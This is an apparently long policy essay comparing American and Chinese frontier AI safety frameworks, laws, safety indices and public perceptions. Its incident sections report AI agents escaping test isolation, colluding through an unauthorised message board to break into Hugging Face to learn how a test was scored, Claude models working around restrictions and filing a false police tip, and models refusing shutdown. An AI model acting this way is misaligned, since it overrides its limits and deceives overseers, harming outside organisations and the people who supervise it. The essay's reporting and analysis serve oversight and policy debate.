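OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each have a safety framework, and they usually publish a system card with a major new model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

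An internal safety group reviews the test results and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can reject them. The company commits to outside testing only where it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. One critic concluded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to a Critical model.

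Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months. The report also covers models that only its own staff use, if they pose much greater risks than earlier ones. If a report covers a model that could automate AI research, and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must show the full version to outside reviewers, who may publish their criticisms. Anthropic chooses these reviewers, but a trust that helps oversee the company must approve them.

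*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. They can see how the company trains a model and whether it follows its own rules, which a tester who receives only the finished model can't.

### What the law and the White House add

California has made some of this compulsory. Its law SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and very large training runs. They must:

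- publish a safety framework and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

A violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

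California's SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish but largely lets them decide what those frameworks say. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore does not prevent a developer from lowering its safeguards in response to a rival that has none.

Legal duties can still widen the range of risks a company considers. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, includes harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections. The European code lists manipulation among the risks developers should assess.

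The White House took a softer approach. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI in general. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

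1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

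The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI already had versions of several of the layers, so the accord probably requires less of them than of a company with weaker internal checks. Neither Mascellino nor Basu reports that a signatory's promises depend on what China does. Trump was therefore willing to ask for some precautions without Chinese agreement, but not legally binding ones.

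### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Marginal risk" to its framework. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires for that capability. It sets three conditions:

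- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to show this.

Under this clause, a belief that a rival is careless can directly lower an American company's standards. But OpenAI has to confirm the carelessness, so a suspicion based on a Chinese company's silence would not be enough. The clause applies equally to American and Chinese rivals.

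The last condition limits how far standards could fall. If protection were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. If the rival had the same clause, it could not respond by going lower, because it would have to stay above OpenAI. A downward spiral therefore needs at least one developer that has not promised to stay above its rivals. But a single such developer could allow all the others to settle just above its level.

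The first condition assumes that one more unsafe model adds little danger if the world already has one. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company's refusal to explain it protects few people. The assumption makes much less sense for loss of control, because each badly controlled system is another chance for something to go wrong. Small increases in risk also add up. If five companies each weaken their safeguards because doing so adds only one percentage point to the risk of a disaster, together they add about five.

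OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, and it appears never to have done so. However, its ordinary review also takes rivals into account. When the safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that other companies apply. The clause's three conditions do not cover that judgment, so a rival's carelessness could influence a release without any public notice.

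In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs but continued those that met its new security rules. This complied with the framework only if the new rules were good enough to count as the required safeguards, which OpenAI decided for itself. OpenAI did not cite a careless rival as a reason to continue.

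Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting its safety framework in August. OpenAI still applied the 2025 version to Astra in September.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic wrote about careless rivals before OpenAI did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, allowed for substantially looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have had to consult governments first. By October 2024 the exception covered any developer that passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the danger.

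In February 2026 Anthropic went further and rewrote the whole policy. It had previously promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

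Anthropic's reason for giving up the promise closely resembles the self-fulfilling argument. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

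Other reasons may also have mattered. Anthropic recommends that companies protect the weights of models that could automate AI research, even against theft by the most capable governments. This would be extremely hard to do quickly, and a company that doubted it could keep such a promise would want to drop it even if all its rivals were careful. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth much.

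Anthropic kept some commitments that do not depend on what rivals do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company will maintain at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters on dangerous requests, limits on access and measures against theft. It will also publish goals for improving its safety work, but it says these are not hard commitments.

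An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Its promise depends on its competitors:

- **If no competitor will soon have such a model**, Anthropic will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
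- **If every competitor with such a model can make that argument**, Anthropic will at least match their precautions and delay if necessary.
- **If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard** that would cost Anthropic no more to copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause if several companies were close together and one of them was careless, but it makes no specific promise to delay. People in Washington and Beijing fear this situation, and in the stag hunt described earlier, it is the one where each side's expectations matter most.

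A rival's secrecy has almost the same effect as carelessness. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' care only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. If a Chinese laboratory came close to building such a model and published nothing about its safeguards, the promise would not apply, even if the laboratory had tested the model thoroughly in private. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

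| Developer | What it would need to know about rivals | What it could or would then do | What happens if it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One of them has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, but keep them above the rival's | Its safeguards stay as they are |
| Anthropic | None of them is close, or all of the close ones are careful | Delay until its own model meets a high standard | It has made no promise to delay |

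If Anthropic uses a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead while overall risk is high, it must explain what it knows about their safeguards and how that affected its decision. It must also describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report. These conditions make the decision visible but, unlike OpenAI's clause, do not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's.

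Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety rules could also depend on what rivals did. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless all the relevant companies used them. Whether Google DeepMind used them itself might depend on whether others did. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model counted as a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If another company released an equally capable model, Meta's model could therefore leave that category without any change to Meta's rules, however carefully the other company had tested its model.

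### Which rivals hurry the laboratories

None of these clauses names China. When American companies have reportedly rushed their tests, the pressure has come mostly from other American companies.

In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk from GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. The launch came a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the schedule had been stressful for its staff.

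A similar dispute followed in April 2025. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI gave testers less than a week to check a major release, and attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It was also relying more on automated tests, which it said could keep up with more frequent releases. Automation can make testing faster and more thorough, so less testing time does not always mean worse testing.

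The strongest evidence of Chinese influence on American labs is OpenAI's response to DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Within days, Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini at the end of that month, but it had already announced that timing in December. On 2 February it launched a research agent called deep research, and it published the agent's system card more than three weeks later. OpenAI said it had tested the agent before launch, but the delay kept outsiders from checking. Altman's remark shows that a Chinese model affected OpenAI's schedule, but there is no good evidence that the model made OpenAI drop a safety test. His remark was also about R1's quality, not how carelessly DeepSeek had built it.

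OpenAI added its clause on careless rivals less than three months after DeepSeek released R1, and wrote at the time about the "continual" spread of frontier AI. DeepSeek's weak safeguards may have made the clause seem more necessary. But the idea was not a response to DeepSeek, because Anthropic's policy had contained similar exceptions since 2023.

In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after R1's release, Dario Amodei said that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too. By that count, an American laboratory had at least twice as many rivals at home as in China. American laboratories also compete for the same investors. Basu reports that while Anthropic prepared its stock market listing, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes American companies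 in an outright race for market share and investors' money.

Fear of China is also behind Anthropic's support for export controls on chips. A company that wants to stay ahead of China can try to slow China down without weakening its own safeguards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure at an American laboratory happened in July 2026, during a test in which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to see how well they could hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

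METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation for any program that runs code written by a model. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity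 unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI previously monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. The wider monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, so a fixed budget covers about a sixth less work. This is much more than the 1% to 2% of training costs that Scott Alexander estimated for state safety rules, although it applies only to the monitored work. A company in a close race has a strong reason to put off such a measure.

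It is less clear whether OpenAI put safety off because of the race. Basu relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks, though OpenAI says the team remains. Both reports came while the company was considering a stock market listing, and neither shows that it relaxed its standards because it thought Chinese laboratories were relaxing theirs.

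Other American labs have had failures like OpenAI's. Mascellino counts four cases that Anthropic disclosed by September in which Claude models escaped from test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta reported an incident of its own in August.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, one model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. According to *Fortune*, the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic said the incidents had done minimal harm,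 but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The incidents make American labs look less careful than their frameworks suggest, but outsiders know so much about the incidents partly because the companies disclosed them and let METR investigate. A Chinese reader who counted only disclosed incidents would judge a secretive lab safer than an open one.

All these incidents happened during testing or internal use, so launch rules like China's chatbot filings would not have caught them. SB 53 covers part of this gap by requiring reports on the risks of internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards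 for research, internal use and public release.

### Slowing down first

Anthropic and OpenAI, both leading laboratories, each slowed down on its own in 2026, though only for a limited time, so competition does not always push companies towards lower standards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage if they misbehaved in the same way. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system behaves. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

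Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company lets evaluators work inside it, as Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models, with help from governments where antitrust law gets in the way. Third, the United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China. The steps can happen in a different order, but most of the early work would be between American companies.

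China's position still limits how far he would go. In his November essay he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If America lost its lead, evidence that China tests its AI very well would not meet that condition.

Some critics think the condition is unnecessary. *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, since only American companies can build a frontier model and the case for waiting on China assumes that China would otherwise overtake them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in one model would turn into military domination, and why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else. Karpf instead objects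 that the head of the company winning the race should not set its pace.

In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei also proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general pacing of frontier development.

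Anthropic did all this when the best Chinese model with public weights was only about three months behind, so six weeks was almost half the gap. The American lead did not necessarily shrink by that much, however, because other American companies could keep training and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

The same facts limit how much the delay improved safety. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 days that Anthropic waited. This fits Gan's finding that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. However, the estimate doesn't include what Anthropic's researchers might learn about security and alignment during the six weeks.

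Other companies may follow Anthropic. OpenAI has supported collective pacing and promised detailed proposals, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's wish to pace alongside Anthropic. Amodei says he has seen companies copy good practices before, especially after job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of one. This is the reverse of the self-fulfilling argument, since each company raises its standards because a rival has. It works only where companies compete for the same people and customers, which American labs do with each other far more than with Chinese ones.

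## How accurate is each side's picture of the other?

Five claims about the rival country often come up in arguments over AI rules. The three about China are false as people usually state them, and the two about America are partly true. The evidence supports a more careful version of each.

| Claim | Verdict | A more accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| "China has no AI safety rules" | False | China has binding AI rules, but few of them address dangerous capabilities |
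| "Chinese tests cover only political content" | False | Political content comes first in the tests for approval, which leave out weapons and loss of control |
| "Chinese labs do no frontier safety work" | False | Some do, but until autumn 2026 the companies published very little of it |
| "America has no AI rules" | Partly true | No federal law sets safety duties for frontier developers, but some states do |
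| "American safety talk is a cover for keeping the lead" | Partly true | Many Americans openly want to keep the lead, and some also accept real costs for safety |

The claim that China has no AI safety rules is the easiest to reject, because China's internet regulator can suspend a chatbot whose maker skips the filing process and has acted against thousands of AI products. Some people who make the claim mean that no binding Chinese rule requires tests of whether a model could help with weapons or escape human control. That is true, but the United States does little better by this standard, since even California's SB 53 largely leaves the choice of tests to the companies.

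Chinese AI tests are only partly political. The China Media Project found that sample questions co-written by a body involved in drafting the testing standard classed public artwork as a possible form of extremism and human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. But most of the risks in the approval tests fall outside "core socialist values". Outside the approval process, a state think tank has measured how readily Chinese coding models write attack code, and Concordia AI tracks biological and chemical risks.

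The claim that Chinese laboratories do no frontier safety work is false. Shanghai AI Lab tests models against published red lines, Tencent has commissioned outside evaluations, and Moonshot deliberately made a model worse at hacking. By SemiAnalysis's count, however, the companies had published little safety work by mid-September 2026.

Chinese critics who say that America has no AI rules are right about Congress, but they overlook state laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, according to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315. Even without a federal safety law, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese regulator suspending a model over a dangerous capability. An emergency order is a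 poor substitute for a rule, though, because developers can't know in advance what standard they have to meet. Neither country is unusual in relying on voluntary measures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most management of AI risks was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write some practices into law.

The claim about American motives is harder to judge. Treasury Secretary Bessent has defined AI safety in terms of which country sets the standard, and Amodei's plan for slowing down includes tighter chip controls on China. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute also found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or lobbying. But Amodei openly stated his wish to keep the lead in the same essay that called for a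 slowdown. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, and OpenAI has accepted higher computing costs to monitor its models. The companies would have had less reason to take these steps if safety were only a cover story.

### One scale for both countries

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to grade American and Chinese companies on the same scale. The institute is a non-profit known for a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause AI training for six months. The index's fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing and whistleblower protection.

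The institute's staff gathered company documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company 35 questions. Five companies replied, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company among them. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six area scores.

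| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
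| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78, roughly a C-, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, roughly a D-. But the American companies vary so much that xAI ranks below two of the Chinese ones. No company got above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

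The size of the gap depends on what the experts were grading. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on them. Current harms covers safety benchmark results, how well safeguards hold up, and the company's record on incidents, privacy and military work. In that area, Z.ai and Alibaba scored just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well ahead of Meta and xAI.

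Chinese companies may do far less testing than their models' behaviour suggests, or they may test without disclosing it. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. The current harms score is also an imperfect measure of conduct, because lawsuits over chatbots and suicide lowered some American companies' scores, and Chinese companies may simply face fewer such lawsuits.

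Disclosure matters a great deal to the overall grade. Companies can earn credit for publishing the instructions they give their chatbots, reporting to a G7 scheme (China is not in the G7) and answering the institute's own questionnaire. They can also earn it for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is more a sign of agreeing with the institute than of being careful. Only one of the six equally weighted areas is based mostly on outcomes. A company that publishes nothing would therefore do badly however careful it is, and publishing a lot could raise even a careless company's grade. DeepSeek's F is strong evidence that it discloses little and weaker evidence that it tests little.

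The grades are also out of date for both countries. The institute stopped collecting evidence before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Tencent, DeepSeek and Moonshot did the safety work they disclosed in the autumn. Moonshot, Tencent and ByteDance are not in the Index. Only one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, works in China.

An index that tests the models directly avoids the disclosure problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces one that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get round refusals. Companies get no credit in this index for writing a policy. But refusing requests is only one part of safety, and a model that always refuses to help with a weapon might still resist being shut down.

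### Can a picture be wrong in detail and right in substance?

An American official could accept all these corrections and still think it reasonable to treat Chinese developers as the careless side, arguing that although China has some rules and some of its laboratories test for catastrophic risks, the leading American companies do much more.

Much of this is right. The Chinese companies failed the Index's testing section. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's safeguards far easier to break than those of American models, and even Concordia AI found lower risk in the GPT and Claude models. On this evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were ahead of the Chinese companies on frontier safety in mid-2026, and probably still are.

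If so, the self-fulfilling argument is a weak explanation of Chinese behaviour. American fear can't have made Chinese developers careless if they already lagged on safety for reasons of their own, such as a shortage of chips or an expectation that they could borrow American solutions.

The details still matter for what the United States should do. The official is comparing China with the three best American companies. If competing with a company with grades like Z.ai's were a good reason for OpenAI to relax its safeguards, competing with xAI would already be one. The size of the lag matters too. In the invented example from the race models, A had reason to rush only once it thought B was likely enough to be hasty. Someone who hears that Chinese laboratories do nothing about safety could easily reach that threshold, while someone who hears that they do less, but more than they did a year ago,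 might not.

It also matters which safety practices lag. Weak safeguards against misuse are most worrying when a company publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then use the model to attack an American target. Looser American safeguards would not prevent such attacks. Evidence that a Chinese company had lost control of a powerful system would be more alarming, but the Index can't establish how likely such a loss is because it relies on what companies disclose.

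The Chinese claim about American motives is also partly right and partly wrong. Washington does restrict chip sales to hold back Chinese AI. But Americans did not invent the danger, and China's own standards committee cites incidents in which models refused to shut down or broke out of tests.

### What people in each country believe

Nobody appears to have published a good survey that asks the public, officials or AI researchers in either country how much effort the other puts into AI safety. The existing polls cover trust, rank or general hostility.

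The closest American figure comes from Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which found that only 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI effectively, while 76% did not. 44% trusted the United States to do so, and 47% did not. Pew interviewed more than 28,000 people outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). In every country Pew surveyed, people who liked China were more likely to trust it on AI. Many Americans were probably judging the Chinese government in general, since few would have known its rules on chatbots.

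Americans' picture of who is ahead is also wrong. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June. Of these, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were equal and 33% were not sure. CAISI's tests a month earlier had suggested that the United States was ahead. People who used AI chatbots were just as likely as others to think China was ahead. This belief about who is ahead, the position belief, could push politicians towards haste even if voters thought Chinese testing was excellent.

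American pollsters, including Change Research, ask about safety and China together, but they usually present the two as a trade-off. The answers don't show whether voters think Chinese developers are careless.

Chinese surveys mostly measure suspicion of American intentions. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025 for its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). About 79% thought America's core strategy was to contain China's development and rise. Respondents also rated 17 threats to China from 1 to 5. Competition with the United States ranked first at 3.60, an American technology blockade third at 3.28, and uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI 13th at 2.86.

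Hostility seems to have grown since then. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* reports that the share of Chinese people who saw the United States as a threat to national security rose from 61% in summer 2025 to 73% in the autumn and winter. None of these questions was about American laboratories.

*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) reports the views of 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua, surveyed in April 2024 by two researchers affiliated with Peking University. About 61% of the students doubted that AI would develop safely without cooperation between the United States and China, and 26% thought it would. The doubters may have distrusted American laboratories, Chinese ones or both. The students also ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction on the list they were given, so many of them may not have been thinking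 about frontier risks.

The views of Chinese experts have to come from what they write. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, complains in an essay that Washington has moved from governing AI towards winning a race, and that people often overlook China's openness to safety talks (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). She also says that many experts on both sides share the same worries about where AI is heading. She criticises Washington's priorities but does not accuse American laboratories of poor testing.

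### Why the pictures go wrong

The most obvious reason each side misjudges the other is that outsiders can't see most of the safety work. Chinese developers say little about theirs, so they appear to do none, while American developers look reckless because they disclose their failures.

Secrecy hides laboratories' goals as well as their tests. For years several American experts insisted that China was not seriously trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts in every field. Thompson recounts that someone then leaked a transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, and it showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to that goal. An American who believed those experts would have thought that Chinese laboratories had little need for research on loss of control.

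Language adds to the problem. The Future of Life Institute gives its experts a short guide to Chinese regulation, partly because some of them know little about recent Chinese law and might otherwise judge Chinese companies by Western habits. Members of Congress probably need such a guide even more. Translation can also change a survey question. The survey of Beijing students translated "transformative AI" as the Chinese for "frontier AI" because that phrase was more familiar. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compared official documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap on several points, such as worries about unreliable systems and opaque algorithms. Sharing these general concerns doesn't mean that both governments take the risk of catastrophe equally seriously.

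The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which leads to mistakes in both directions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." To show why this claim deserves caution, the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised government policy, while Alibaba's named some but also promoted official ones. According to the project, ten of the 17 companies that signed China's safety pledge had helped draft the testing standard behind such answers. The project goes too far when it infers from this that the pledge also puts political security first. A company can censor a chatbot and also test whether it helps with cyberattacks, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which both signed, have since taken safety steps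 unrelated to censorship.

People also tend to assume that the other side thinks as they do, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders look at the evidence without that conclusion in mind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists generally expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden jump as software improves itself. A laboratory that puts off work on loss of control looks reckless to someone who expects the jump, but it may look sensible to someone who expects decades of gradual progress. Chinese observers make a similar mistake when they look for a commercial motive behind every American warning. People can also exaggerate the differences between the two sides. Martin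 Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies are more focused on AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe.

Finally, many of the people who describe the other country have a stake in the description. In April 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. A halt needs Chinese agreement, so the group has a reason to collect encouraging statements. One person it cites is Yi Zeng, who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. His statements are genuine, but a collection of such statements can't show how common these views are among officials.

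The Chinese experts whom foreigners meet may also be unrepresentative. China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes grew out of a group with strong international connections, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says it gave more influence to experts who seem genuinely worried about catastrophe. Americans at conferences are most likely to talk to these experts, who do not run China's internet regulator.

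Chinese institutions also have reasons to report selectively. According to a CISS commentary, a Chinese open-source model helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, though a review of the technical reports found little sign of that. American companies have an interest in describing China as close behind when they ask for fewer rules or more money. Evidence is more convincing when it embarrasses its publisher, as the Chinese tests of coding models and OpenAI's account of its own agents did.

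## Would better information about the rival help?

If each side misjudges the other partly because it can't see the other's safety work, seeing more of it should help. But the same disclosure might show that the rival is stronger than people thought, or that it really is careless. The two governments agreed in 2026 to start exchanging information about AI risks, but have said little publicly about what they have exchanged so far.

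### Safety in parallel

Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now and proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other did. Talks would help both sides learn to build AI more safely and let each see how the other handles the dangers.

The talks don't require trust. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously and test for it, Sheehan writes, the Americans can't just take their word for it. But they can ask how the test works and what happens when a model fails, and people who have done the work will have better answers than people who haven't. The talks would build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, not in its intentions. Sheehan accepts that officials who understand a risk may still do nothing about it.

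Sharing test methods is also risky, because working out how to test for a new ability can come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan would share only techniques that add much more safety than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. There is no agreed way to measure those percentages, so officials would have to argue over each case. When the details are too sensitive to share, he suggests discussing broader approaches to testing.

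He rules out a bargain in which China would do more on safety in return for looser American chip controls. Safety problems keep changing, so solving them takes sustained motivation, and he thinks a government that treated safety as a concession would do the work half-heartedly. The bargain would also give Beijing a reason to hold back safety work until Washington loosened the controls. A shortage of chips may be limiting Chinese safety tests, which is the best argument for the trade, but a company that received more chips could just as easily use them to train a bigger model.

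### What the two governments have set up

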